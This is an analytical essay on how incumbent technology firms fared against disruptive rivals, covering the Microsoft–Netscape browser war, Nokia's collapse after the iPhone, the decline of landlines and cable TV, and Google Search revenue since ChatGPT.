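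Most of this growth did not require anyone to abandon Navigator. An early lead is worth little when most eventual users have yet to arrive. Suppose ten million people use the web, eight million of them with Navigator and half a million with Internet Explorer. Thirty million more then join, and 60 percent of them use the Internet Explorer that came with their computer and the rest use Navigator. Navigator's share falls from 80 to 50 percent and Internet Explorer's rises from 5 to 46 percent, although nobody has switched. By Microsoft's own count, 57 percent of the people who started browsing in the second half of 1997 used Internet Explorer.

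AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998 for $4.2 billion in shares. A report to AOL's board had predicted that the share of Netscape's browser, Navigator, would fall below 40 percent within two years. Even after the purchase, AOL kept supplying its subscribers with Internet Explorer, which preserved AOL's place on the Windows desktop. By 2006, Netscape's browsers accounted for less than 1 percent of browser use.

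### What the courts decided

The US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. In November 1999 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for PCs with Intel-compatible processors, and that it had fought Netscape to protect that monopoly. The Department of Justice had argued that Microsoft could do this without dominating browsers, as long as it stopped any rival browser from becoming popular enough to attract developers. Microsoft replied that the judge had also found benefits for consumers, since competition had improved both browsers and Microsoft's free browser had made the web cheaper to use.

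In June 2000 Jackson ordered Microsoft to be split in two. A year later the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2001) cancelled the break-up. It also reversed his ruling that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers. ITPro Today's *Analysis of the Appellate Court Opinion on Microsoft's Antitrust Case* explains that the court did so because the case had never clearly defined that market. But the court upheld the central finding that Microsoft had broken the law to keep its monopoly in operating systems. eWEEK reported that both sides claimed victory.

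Microsoft and the government then settled, and a judge approved the terms in 2002. PC makers gained the right to install rival browsers and hide Microsoft's, and Microsoft could not punish them for it. Microsoft had to publish the APIs its own browser used, but could leave the browser's code in Windows. The restrictions lasted until 2011. They came too late for Netscape. They may have made Microsoft more careful with the next generation of web companies, but nobody can measure how much that mattered.

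### Money, distribution or quality

Jackson thought Internet Explorer's quality was necessary to its success but not decisive. The browser gained little share until its third version, when ordinary users could no longer see much difference between it and Navigator. But its share was already climbing fast months before the fourth version, the first to beat Navigator in a significant number of reviews. Microsoft's researchers reported in 1998 that customers saw the two browsers as equal and had no strong reason to switch.

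The economic evidence also favours distribution. Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice*, found that distribution with new PCs had a larger effect than technical improvement on which browsers people used and how quickly they moved to new versions. *Channels vs. Superior Product* (2006) quotes an estimate that distribution mattered twice as much as technical improvement in how fast browsers spread.

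Money mattered less than DeLong's use of the case implies. Microsoft spent about $130 million a year on development and marketing, equal to about 6 percent of its profit in 1996 and less than 2 percent in 1999. It also paid internet providers and lost licence fees, but it could easily afford the whole campaign. Spending on AI data centres now takes a far larger part of the incumbents' cash, so the browser war is poor evidence that they can keep it up until their challengers give in.

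Jackson also found that free bundling alone would not have beaten Navigator, because PC makers could still have met the demand for it. Microsoft also needed restrictive contracts, which PC makers signed because they could not do business without Windows. The appeals court accepted that a monopolist may give its browser away, but it found the exclusive deals with internet providers and most of the restrictions on PC makers illegal. An incumbent that only gave its product away would therefore be using the weaker part of Microsoft's strategy.

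Distribution is also harder to block now. In the 1990s downloading a browser over a telephone line was slow and often failed, and people used fewer than 2 percent of the discs that companies posted to households. A chatbot opens in any browser within seconds. But default settings still affect which products people use. Takshashila Institution's *Browser Choice vs Defaults* (2026) summarises a study of a rule that made phones ask users to choose a browser. After 15 months, Firefox use was 113 percent higher on iPhones, from a small base, and 12 percent higher on Android phones than it would have been without the rule.

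Internet Explorer later lost its own lead. Microsoft released no major new version between 2001 and 2006, and Google introduced Chrome in 2008. *The rise of Chrome* finds that Chrome was better than its rivals on most common technical tests throughout its rise, although Google's brand and marketing may have helped a great deal. Being the default on Windows protected Internet Explorer while it was about as good as the alternatives, but protected it much less once it fell behind.

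### The markets Microsoft missed

Microsoft's internet division wanted a browser that worked well on every kind of computer, while the Windows group wanted to give people a reason to buy the newest Windows. Gates usually sided with the internet division while Netscape was a threat, but once the threat had passed he put the browser under the Windows group. Silverberg and many of his colleagues left. Bresnahan and colleagues compare this with IBM's decision to end the independence of its PC group, but they hesitate to call Microsoft's move a mistake, because it protected Windows and Office, "the two largest profit streams ever created".

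The web became a platform for software without Netscape. Google, which started in 1998, ran its search engine and advertisements in any browser, including Microsoft's, while MSN remained a distant second or third among web portals. Microsoft then fell behind in smartphones too. It had sold phone software for years before Apple's iPhone appeared in 2007, but most phone makers chose Google's Android, and in 2015 Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion on the phone business it had bought from Nokia. Petri's *20 Years Later* (2015) argued that Microsoft faced a threat almost identical to the one Netscape had posed, and that this time it was losing.

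Microsoft's accounts, including its *Financial Highlights* for the 1990s and *Selected Financial Data* for 2001 to 2005, show little sign of it. The company's financial years end in June.

| Year | Revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1995, Gates's memo | $6.1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 1999, AOL completes its purchase of Netscape | $19.7 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 2005, Google an established rival | $39.8 billion | $12.3 billion |
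| 2007, first iPhone | $51.1 billion | $14.1 billion |
| 2015, phone write-off | $93.6 billion | $12.2 billion |
| 2026 | $331.8 billion | $133.7 billion |

Microsoft's revenue grew by about 30 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, 12 percent a year from 2000 to 2005 and 9 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. It fell in only two years, 2009 and 2016. Profit was less steady, and was weak in 2015 mostly because of the phone write-off. The web helped Microsoft a great deal during the browser war. Microsoft's *Management's Discussion and Analysis* for 1999 reports revenue from Windows and related server software of $4.9 billion in 1997 and $8.5 billion in 1999.

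Microsoft's revenue has grown by about 12 percent a year on average since 2015, mainly because the company rebuilt itself around renting out computing power and software over the internet. Quartz (2026) reports that yearly revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, passed $100 billion for the first time in the 2026 financial year, nearly a third of the company's total. Operating profit, which leaves out gains on the company's stakes in AI labs, was $155.2 billion, according to Microsoft (2026). Revenue from devices and from Windows sold through PC makers fell by 7 percent in the last quarter of that year.

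Microsoft failed to lead in at least two new markets, search and phones, which made other companies rich. Offices kept buying PCs with Windows and Office, so Microsoft lost potential growth but not the income it already had. IBM had similarly survived losing the PC market. Its large losses came later, when customers began moving work off its mainframes. Ferguson's claim that AI will make today's technology companies obsolete is about their existing markets, so a company's failure to lead in AI would not by itself confirm it.

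If an incumbent lost only the next market today, though, its shareholders would lose more than Microsoft's did. Microsoft had put little money into search and phones before it lost them, and its $7.6 billion write-off was about 8 percent of one year's revenue. Today's incumbents are paying for AI data centres in advance.

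## Nokia, landline telephones and cable television

Microsoft withstood missing the smartphone market because it still had Windows and Office, but Nokia had no comparable business. Nokia was the world's largest maker of mobile phones when Apple launched the iPhone in June 2007, and phones brought in about three-quarters of its revenue. Five years later its phone business was losing money. Landline telephones and cable television, the other two examples that Ferguson cites, have declined much more slowly, and millions of American homes still pay for both.

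### Nokia's phone business after the iPhone

| Year | Nokia's share of smartphones sold | Phone sales | Operating profit on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 49% | €37.7 billion | €7.6 billion |
| 2008 | 41% | €35.1 billion | €5.8 billion |
| 2009 | 39% | €27.9 billion | €3.3 billion |
| 2010 | 34% | €29.1 billion | €3.5 billion |
| 2011 | about 16% | €23.9 billion | €0.9 billion |
| 2012 | about 5% | €15.7 billion | –€1.1 billion |

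The sales and profits are Nokia's own figures, and the market shares up to 2010 come from Vuori and Huy (2016), *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*. For 2011 and 2012, Nokia reported sales of 77.3 million and 35.1 million smartphones (Nokia, 2012; Nokia, 2013), and the research firm IDC put the whole market at roughly 490 million and 710 million.

Nokia's sales at first gave little sign that the iPhone was a threat. Nokia (2008) reported that revenue rose by 24 percent in 2007. Part of that came from combining its network-equipment business with Siemens's, but phone sales alone rose by about 12 percent and the profit on them by about half. Phone sales then fell by 7 percent in 2008, which Nokia blamed on the global slowdown and unstable exchange rates, and by 21 percent in 2009. The explanation was reasonable, since consumers were cutting back, and Nokia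 reported a 5 percent recovery in 2010. In the first quarter of 2011, according to results reproduced by BGR, phone sales were still 6 percent higher than a year earlier. By then the iPhone had been on sale for almost four years, nearly as long as ChatGPT has been available now.

The smartphone market grew so fast that Nokia sold more smartphones even as it lost market share. The research firm Gartner counted about 122 million smartphones sold in 2007 and 297 million in 2010, so Nokia's sales rose from about 60 million to about 100 million while its share fell from 49 to 34 percent.

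Nokia's profit margin was a better warning. Operating profit on phones fell from 20% of sales in 2007 to 12% in 2009. The margin stayed at 12% in 2010 even though sales recovered, so the recession could no longer explain it.

### From handsets to operating systems

Until 2007 phone makers competed mainly on hardware, such as radio technology and cameras, and Nokia excelled at it. The first iPhone was worse by that standard. For example, it lacked the fast 3G connection that Nokia's N95 already had. But it had a large touch screen and an operating system that Apple had developed from the one on its computers. Vuori and Huy describe this as the first time that software, rather than radio technology, set phones apart.

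Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and Google opened a store for Android, its free operating system, that October. Buyers now had a reason to care how many programs other companies had written for a phone. The applications barrier that had protected Windows now protected Apple and Google. A company that made excellent handsets could no longer make up for a poor operating system with its next handset.

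Nokia had foreseen some of this and announced its own store, Ovi, in August 2007, almost a year before Apple's opened. Its weak point was Symbian, its main smartphone operating system, which developers inside and outside the company found difficult to work with. Nokia also modified Symbian separately for many of its phones, and each modified version added to its software engineers' work. Nokia planned to replace Symbian with a second system, MeeGo, but only after several more generations of phones.

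Samsung, which had no strong operating system of its own, adopted Android and doubled its share of smartphones to 8 percent in 2010. Nokia kept its own software because it thought this would protect its profit.

Nokia did not fail for lack of money. It spent €5.9 billion on research and development in 2009, including its network business, while Apple spent about $1.3 billion on all its products that financial year. Nokia had the advantage that DeLong attributes to rich incumbents, the ability to outspend their challengers.

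### Why Nokia's managers reacted late

Vuori and Huy carried out 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers, and with outside experts, between late 2012 and early 2014. They found that Nokia knew about the iPhone in considerable detail about a year before its launch. A market review had identified the lack of touch screens as the company's biggest weakness. The chief executive forwarded the warning with an instruction to act on it, and then raised touch screens at every executive meeting.

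The study's explanation is that people at different levels feared different things. Top managers, who met customers and watched competitors, feared Apple, Google and their own shareholders. They pressed middle managers to deliver quickly without telling them how serious the threat was. Middle managers saw less of the market, and some thought the iPhone was a bad phone or Symbian was better than its rivals. They mostly feared their superiors and other departments. Many described a culture of fear that went back to the previous chief executive, who had become chairman and had a reputation for shouting.

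Middle managers therefore held back bad news. Some hid poor results from usability tests, and one group faked progress with a demonstration. A director feared losing his job unless his unit promised more than it could do. The top management team included no software engineers, who might have spotted the problem, and one executive believed a touch-screen phone was almost ready when it was far behind schedule. Top managers responded to the optimistic reports by setting tight deadlines, and the company moved engineers from the operating system to the next handset. In late 2008 Nokia announced the N97, which was meant to beat the iPhone but which Nokia's people later called a fiasco. Its first high-end phone with only a touch screen, the N8, arrived in October 2010.

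People who explain a failure afterwards may blame a frightening boss rather than their own decisions. Vuori and Huy tried to limit this by asking people at several levels about the same events and checking their answers against internal documents. They also sent a summary to 331 managers and invited disagreement. Only 37 replied, and all but three confirmed the main findings.

Other phone makers did badly too. Between 2007 and 2010, Motorola's share of all mobile phones fell from 14 to 2 percent and Sony Ericsson's from 9 to 3 percent, and both had turned to Android by the end of 2010. Fear probably slowed Nokia down, but without it the company would still have had to compete with Apple and Google in software.

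### The collapse and the sale to Microsoft

In February 2011 Nokia's new chief executive, Stephen Elop, who had come from Microsoft, chose Microsoft's Windows Phone to replace Symbian. Nokia did not introduce its first Windows phones, the Lumia models, until October, and until then it was selling smartphones with an operating system it had publicly abandoned. It sold 28.6 million smartphones in the last quarter of 2010, 19.6 million a year later and 6.6 million a year after that, of which 4.4 million were Lumias. Nokia's market share had already been falling for three years, but the announcement probably made it fall much faster.

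Microsoft agreed in September 2013 to buy the phone business and license Nokia's patents for €5.4 billion, less than the phones had earned in 2007 alone. In 2015 it wrote off $7.6 billion, most of what the purchase had cost, and announced up to 7,800 job cuts at the same time.

Nokia survived as a maker of network equipment, a business with sales of €13.8 billion in 2012, nearly as much as phones. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) describes how the company made the change. Nokia had little money tied up in buildings and machines, which helped. Its capital expenditure in 2008 was €889 million, under 2 percent of revenue, and at the end of 2012 it still had €4.4 billion more in cash and similar assets than it owed.

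### Landline telephones

The first commercial mobile phone service in the United States opened in Chicago in 1983, and landlines kept spreading for years. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables* shows that the share of homes with a telephone rose from 93 percent in 1980 to 97.6 percent in 2000, though mobile phones probably contributed to the increase. Another official survey found that 94.6 percent of households had a phone in 2000, and the telecoms regulator, the FCC, thought the true figure was probably in between.

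| Date | Homes with a landline | Homes with only mobile phones |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 95–98% | few |
| Early 2006 | 87.5% | 10.5% |
| Late 2015 | 48.5% | 48.3% |
| Late 2018 | 39.7% | 57.1% |
| Late 2023 (share of adults) | 23.5% | 76.0% |

The figures from 2006 onwards come from a large government health survey, which Blumberg and Luke have reported on for two decades in *Wireless Substitution*. The last row counts adults because the survey stopped publishing household figures. In late 2018 the adult and household figures differed by less than half a percentage point.

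Many people stopped using their landlines long before they stopped paying for them. Blumberg and Luke (2019) found that in late 2018, 15 percent of homes had both a landline and a mobile but took all or almost all their calls on the mobile. A phone company's count of its customers therefore showed the change later than a count of calls would have.

### Cable television

Netflix began streaming films and series in 2007. The traditional television bundle, a package of channels from a cable, satellite or phone company, kept growing until 2012, when it reached 101 million American households. The number is now less than half that, according to S&P Global's *Has streaming hurt or helped TV revenue?* (2025).

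Surveys that also count bundles delivered over the internet, such as YouTube TV, show a slower decline. Leichtman Research Group found that 88 percent of homes with a television had some live pay-TV service in 2012, 79 percent in 2017 and 66 percent in 2022 (TV Technology, *U.S. Households With Live Pay-TV Service Subscriptions Declines To 66%*). The share was 64 percent by 2023 (Digital TV News, *64% of U.S. TV households have a live pay-TV service*). Estimates vary with the definition, and Parks Associates puts pay TV at 41 percent of all households and subscription streaming at 91 percent.

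According to S&P Global, traditional television revenue fell in 2018 for the first time since streaming began, six years after the number of subscribers peaked. The only earlier fall was in 1994. A cable company that loses 4 percent of its customers in a year but raises its prices by 5 percent still takes in slightly more money.

### What slowed the decline

Many older customers never switched, and the change came largely through younger people who never signed up. Blumberg and Luke (2024) found that 90 percent of adults aged 30 to 34 relied only on mobile phones in late 2023, compared with 55 percent of those aged 65 and over. Similarly, 30 percent of homes without pay TV in 2023 had never had it, and most of the people in that group were under 35. Moving house also gave people a reason to reconsider. In 2006, when few people had given up their landlines, 22.5 percent of adult renters had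 only mobile phones, compared with 5.1 percent of homeowners.

Bundles and contracts made leaving less attractive. Cable companies sold television, internet access and a landline together at a discount, so a household that dropped one of them saved less than its separate price. For years, much live sport was available only through the television bundle. The companies later added streaming. Charter, one of the largest cable companies, agreed with Disney in September 2023 to include Disney's streaming services at no extra charge, and S&P Global's *Pay TV reinvented* (2026) describes other providers doing the same to keep customers.

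The incumbents also owned much of what replaced their products. AT&T and Verizon, which grew out of the old local telephone companies, became two of the largest mobile operators, so many households that gave up a landline kept paying the same company. The FCC's *Protecting Consumers and Promoting Modern Networks* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of households still have the old copper phone service. AT&T plans to stop offering it in most of its territory by the end of 2029, according to Axios' *The long, slow death of the landline phone* (2025), and it is moving the remaining customers to its own wireless and broadband services.

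Cable companies had a similar advantage because they sold the broadband connections that streaming needs. Many viewers also switched from one bundle of channels to another. S&P Global's *Cutting the traditional TV cord* (2026) found that 47 percent of people without a traditional service subscribed to an internet-delivered one instead. Cable companies lost those customers, but channel owners kept collecting fees.

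### How the speeds compare

| Incumbent product | Rival's launch | First fall in revenue | Half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's computers | Personal computers, 1975 | 16 years (1991) | Never |
| Nokia's phones | iPhone, 2007 | 1 year (2008) | 5 years (2012) |
| Landlines | Mobile phone service, 1983 | about 18 years (fall in number of lines) | about 32 years (2015) |
| Traditional TV bundle | Netflix streaming, 2007 | 11 years (2018) | at most 18 years (by 2025) |

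For IBM and Nokia, "half the peak" refers to revenue. For landlines it refers to the share of homes that have one, and for cable television to the number of homes with a traditional bundle. The number of lines is also used as a proxy for landline revenue, because phone companies' accounts combine landlines with internet access and business services.

The comparison depends heavily on the rivals' launch dates, because some rivals took much longer than others to become serious competitors. A mobile phone in 1983 cost thousands of dollars and weighed nearly a kilogram, and Netflix's streaming service started with about a thousand titles, while the iPhone was a serious rival within a year or two. Measured from each product's own peak, the landline took about 15 years to halve, the television bundle at most 13, and Nokia's phone sales five. The recession also partly caused the first fall in Nokia's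 revenue. If 2008 and 2009 are excluded, the iPhone took four years to reduce Nokia's sales.

Ferguson's prediction that AI will move faster than earlier disruptions is therefore easy to meet if the comparison is with landlines, but hard to meet if it is with Nokia.

### Why Nokia fell so quickly

Phone buyers made a new choice every couple of years, often because their mobile contract came with a new handset. Suppose a phone maker and a cable company have 100 customers each, and half of those who reconsider their choice switch to a rival. If people replace their phones every two years, 50 of the phone maker's customers choose again this year and 25 switch. The phone maker earns money only when it sells a phone, so its revenue halves that year. If 10 of the cable company's customers reconsider in the same year, five leave and its revenue falls by 5 percent.

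Switching from Nokia was also easy. In most countries, customers could keep their phone number by moving their SIM card from a Nokia to an iPhone, and the same shops and mobile operators sold both. Few Symbian users had bought many apps that they would lose by switching. App stores later made it harder to leave an iPhone or Android phone, which helps explain why so few customers returned to Nokia for the Lumia.

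The iPhone and its Android rivals could also use networks that already existed, as chatbots can use the phones and computers people already have. Mobile operators, by contrast, had to put up masts across the country before people could rely on a mobile phone at home, and streaming had to wait for fast home broadband.

AI needs new data centres, and the hyperscalers own many of them, so their position looks more like AT&T's than Nokia's. But AT&T sold mobile service directly to the households that gave up their landlines, while a hyperscaler that rents computing power to an AI lab does not deal with the lab's users.

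## Google Search since ChatGPT

Of the four hyperscalers, Google is in the position most like AT&T's, because it also deals every day with the people who might leave its old product and can offer them the replacement itself. Ferguson objects that the replacement would earn much less.

For more than three years, Alphabet's accounts gave this objection little support. Google's search revenue grew faster after it added AI answers, rising 17 to 19 percent a year between late 2025 and mid-2026. Growth fell to 12 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and Alphabet said one reason was the low earnings of its own AI product.

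### How a search earns money

Advertisers bid to appear when someone searches for particular words, such as "car insurance". Google runs an auction for each search, ranks the advertisements by the bid and by how likely people are to click, and charges an advertiser only when somebody does click. Search revenue is therefore a product of four numbers:

search revenue = queries × ads shown per query × clicks per ad shown × price per click

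Google earns just under 4 cents per search on average. Search brought in $198 billion in 2024, and Google said in early 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year. For illustration, if Google showed 500 ads across 1,000 searches and people clicked on 4 percent of them, it would get 20 clicks. At $2 each, it would earn $40, or 4 cents a search.

Revenue varies widely between searches. An analyst on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) said about 20 percent of queries were commercial. If those queries bring in nearly all the money, each is worth about 20 cents and the rest are worth almost nothing. SparkToro, a market research firm, estimated in 2024 that nearly 60 percent of Google searches in the United States ended without a click.

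AI-written answers can reduce Google's search revenue in three ways. They take up the part of the screen where ads used to go, they may give people what they wanted before they reach an ad, and a single chatbot conversation can replace several searches. The price per click could rise, however, since someone who still clicks after reading a full answer may be closer to buying. The searches that earn the most from ads should also be affected least, because someone who needs a new boiler still has to find a company to install it, while someone who asks when the Suez Canal opened needs only the date.

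### From the "code red" to AI Mode

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google's own researchers had published the transformer, the design ChatGPT is built on, in 2017, but the company had not released a chatbot to the public. Reinganum's model predicts this kind of delay from an incumbent that is still profiting from its existing business.

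In February 2023 Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that the profit margin on search would now fall for ever. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the same week. An advertisement for it contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Over the following year Bing gained less than one percentage point of the search market.

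Google changed search gradually. It began a limited trial of AI-written answers in May 2023 and a year later launched AI Overviews, short summaries above the usual results, for everyone in the United States. In the first weeks, one summary recommended glue as a pizza ingredient. AI Mode, which replaces the results page with a conversation, opened to all American users in May 2025. By that October, AI Overviews had more than two billion users and AI Mode had 75 million daily users.

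| Quarter | Search revenue | Growth on a year earlier | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | $42.6 billion | –2% | ChatGPT |
| Q2 2023 | $42.6 billion | 5% | Trial of AI answers |
| Q2 2024 | $48.5 billion | 14% | AI Overviews |
| Q2 2025 | $54.2 billion | 12% | AI Mode in the US |
| Q3 2025 | $56.6 billion | 15% | AI Mode worldwide |
| Q4 2025 | $63.1 billion | 17% | |
| Q1 2026 | about $60.3 billion | 19% | |
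| Q2 2026 | about $63.4 billion | 17% | |
| Q3 2026 | $63.4 billion | 12% | |

Alphabet reports this revenue under "Google Search & other", which includes ads in Gmail, Maps and its app store. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, gave the growth rates for the three quarters before the slowdown on earnings calls. They were 17 percent for the last quarter of 2025 (*Q4 earnings call*), 19 percent for the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1 2026 earnings call*) and 17 percent for the second (*Q2 2026 earnings call*). The two approximate amounts were calculated by applying those rates to revenue from a year earlier.

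Search revenue fell in the quarter when ChatGPT appeared, but that was part of a general advertising slump after the pandemic. Growth of 19 percent in early 2026 was the fastest in about four years. Even after the slowdown, search revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 60 percent higher than in the same quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT.

### What Alphabet said about AI answers in 2025

Analysts had been asking whether AI answers earned as much as ordinary results. On the October 2025 call, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that AI Overviews earned money "at approximately the same rate", even with the ads Google already placed above, below and inside them. He called this a good baseline for improvement.

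Alphabet never published the calculation. When an analyst asked about clicks per query, conversion rates and prices, Schindler gave one overall rate and did not say whether it compared the same kinds of query. The growth that followed is nonetheless consistent with his answer. An AI Overview sits on top of a normal results page, so the page can still carry the usual ads.

He was much more careful about AI Mode, saying that Google was only testing ads there and that it was too early to discuss the results. But AI Mode queries had doubled in the quarter before that call, so Alphabet could not yet vouch for the earnings of a product that was growing very quickly. When Alphabet admitted a year later that AI Mode earned less, it was not withdrawing its claim about AI Overviews.

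### The third quarter of 2026

Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2026, published on 28 October, showed that search queries had grown at their fastest rate in five years. Search revenue grew by 12 percent, below the 15 percent analysts expected, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

Alphabet gave three explanations: currency movements that had reduced the dollar value of foreign sales, changes in some advertisers' spending, and AI Mode. MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) reports that AI Mode queries are on average three times as long as traditional searches but earn less for now. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) notes that Schindler did not say how much less. He said that most AI Mode queries were "incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them on Google,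 and that many came before the buyer had settled on a product.

Alphabet's quarterly filing allows a partial check because it splits revenue growth into clicks and price. Rijo (2026) reports the 2026 figures in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, and Schindler gave the 2025 figures.

| Growth on a year earlier | Q3 2025 | First half of 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid clicks | 7% | about 12–13% | 8% |
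| Price per click | 7% | about 4% | 4% |
| Search revenue | 15% | about 18% | 12% |

The middle column is an estimate calculated from the filing's figures for the first nine months (clicks up 11 percent, price up 4 percent). It suggests that the slowdown during 2026 came almost entirely from clicks. Currency cannot explain that, since a weaker euro changes the dollar value of a German click but not the number of clicks, though it may have hidden a faster rise in local prices. Growth in clicks fell while growth in queries rose, so Google was doing worse at turning queries into ad clicks than it had a few months earlier. Ferguson had predicted this break between queries and ad clicks, but clicks were still growing slightly faster than in the third quarter of 2025.

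Weak spending by advertisers could also have reduced clicks. YouTube is a rough guide to the size of this effect because it sells ads to many of the same companies and has no equivalent of AI Mode. Its advertising growth slowed from 13 percent in the second quarter to 9 percent in the third. If the same causes also slowed search growth by four points, they would account for most of its five-point slowdown. The comparison is crude, because YouTube has problems of its own and a single quarter may be unusual, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole slowdown to AI.

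### What the slowdown cost

If search had kept growing at 17 percent, it would have brought in about $66.2 billion in the third quarter. It brought in $63.4 billion, about $2.8 billion less. Based on the YouTube comparison, search would have grown 13 percent without any problem specific to it, so AI Mode might explain only about $0.6 billion of the shortfall.

Either figure is small beside the $51.4 billion that Alphabet spent on capex in the same quarter, but a lasting difference in growth would matter more. From its level in the third quarter of 2026, search revenue would reach about $101 billion a quarter after three more years of growth at 17 percent a year, or $89 billion at 12 percent. The difference is about $50 billion a year, or roughly one quarter's capex at the current rate.

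According to the table of revenues, Search brought in about as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, whereas in the three previous years it had grown by 2 to 4 percent between those quarters. If revenue stayed flat from quarter to quarter for a year, annual growth would fall to zero, so the next two or three quarters will show much more clearly than this one whether growth is stopping.

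The cloud business more than made up for the shortfall. Its revenue rose from $15.2 billion to $30.7 billion in a year, while search revenue rose by $6.8 billion. Its operating margin was also approaching that of advertising. 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call, gives the cloud margin as 36.2 percent, up from 23.7 percent a year earlier. The segment that contains search, YouTube and subscriptions had a margin of 38.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025, or about 42 percent without a European fine.

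Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Alphabet's operating profit at $40.6 billion, of which the cloud earned $11.1 billion. The rest of the company therefore earned $29.5 billion, up from $27.6 billion a year earlier. These figures include fines of about $3.5 billion in 2025 and $1.0 billion in 2026. Without the fines, profit outside the cloud fell from about $31.1 billion to $30.5 billion and the margin from about 36 to 31 percent, although revenue grew by 11 percent.

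The estimate for "everything else" covers the driverless-car company Waymo and much of Alphabet's central AI research as well as search, and the lower margin may come mostly from research and from depreciation on new servers. The margin is still worth watching, because Nokia's margin was a clearer warning than its sales. Nearly all of Alphabet's profit growth now comes from a business that depends on building data centres.

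Some Google Cloud customers compete with Google Search. Pichai said in 2025 that nine of the ten leading AI labs used Google Cloud, and that Anthropic planned to use up to a million TPUs, Google's own AI chips. People outside these companies can't tell how Google's cloud revenue from a question asked to Claude compares with the ad revenue it would have earned if the user had searched Google instead.

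### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent on 29 October, erasing about $500 billion of market value. EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026) reports that this was a record for the company in dollars, though Nvidia had lost $593 billion in a day in January 2025.

Search was only one of the disappointments. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, and it earned $2.12 a share when analysts expected about $3. Most of the earnings shortfall came from an $8.7 billion paper loss on stakes in other companies, chiefly SpaceX, which is unrelated to Google's users. The cloud business grew 103 percent, but MarketWatch quotes Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik as saying that large investors had hoped for more than 115 percent.

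A small change in investors' long-run expectations is enough to cause a $500 billion loss in Alphabet's value over $2.8 billion of missing revenue. A common way to estimate a company's value is to divide its yearly cash payout by the gap between the return investors demand and the growth they expect. If they demand 8 percent and expect growth of 4 percent, the gap is 4 points. If they lower their growth expectation to 3.4 percent, the gap becomes 4.6 points and the company loses 13 percent of its value. Investors only had to think that Alphabet would grow a little more slowly for a long time, or would have to spend more to grow, not that chatbots would destroy search.

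### People who stay with Google and use AI Mode

A slowdown in search revenue could mean that people are using AI Mode instead of ordinary search, which Google can try to fix by selling more ads in AI Mode. It could also mean that people are switching to ChatGPT and its rivals, which leaves Google with fewer people to show ads to.

Whether AI Mode raises or lowers Google's revenue depends on how much an AI Mode query earns compared with an ordinary search, and on what share of AI Mode queries replace ordinary searches. Suppose people used to make 100 searches, each earning 1 unit of revenue. They now make 20 AI Mode queries, of which 12 are new and 8 replace ordinary searches, so 92 ordinary searches remain. If each AI Mode query earns 0.3 units, total revenue is 98, a fall of 2 percent even though total queries have risen by 12 percent. If each earns 0.5 units, total revenue is 102.

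In general, AI Mode adds revenue when its earning rate is higher than the share of its queries that displaced ordinary ones. Schindler's statement that most of its queries are incremental puts that share below one half. But Alphabet has not published either number or explained how it decides which queries are incremental, so it is still unclear whether AI Mode adds revenue. The rule also assumes that the displaced searches were of average value. Google loses more than the example suggests if people mostly move shopping questions to AI Mode, and less if they mostly move homework questions.

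Independent studies show a clear drop in clicks when Google displays an AI summary, though most measure clicks on links to other websites, not ads. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of searches that produced an AI summary and in 15 percent of those that did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary 1 percent of the time, and they ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary. Google rejected the study's methods, and the two groups of searches did differ, since AI summaries appear more often for long questions, where people might not have clicked on a result anyway.

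This lost traffic hurts publishers far more than Google, which earns nothing when someone clicks an ordinary result. Google loses a little indirectly, because it also sells ads on other websites. It showed 14 percent fewer of these ads in the third quarter of 2026, but their price rose by 14 percent, which made up almost all the difference.

There is less evidence on ads. The marketing agency Seer Interactive studied informational queries for 42 of its clients. On queries that showed an AI Overview, the share of ads that people clicked fell from about 20 percent in mid-2024 to about 6 percent in September 2025. Google's total paid clicks still grew by 7 percent that quarter, so the fall could not have been typical of search as a whole. This is probably because informational queries carry few ads, so even a steep fall costs Google little. Google was also showing ads on more kinds of searches.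 Its AI Max tool, which matches ads to searches that advertisers had not thought to bid on, had hundreds of thousands of users by October 2025.

### People who take their questions elsewhere

Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified in May 2025 that searches in Safari had fallen the previous month for the first time in more than twenty years, and he blamed AI. Alphabet's shares fell by about 7 percent that day. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple's devices. Both statements can be true, since people can also search through Google's own app or through Chrome. Cue also had a reason to stress the threat from AI, because Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be Safari's default search engine, and the court hearing his testimony was considering whether to ban such payments.

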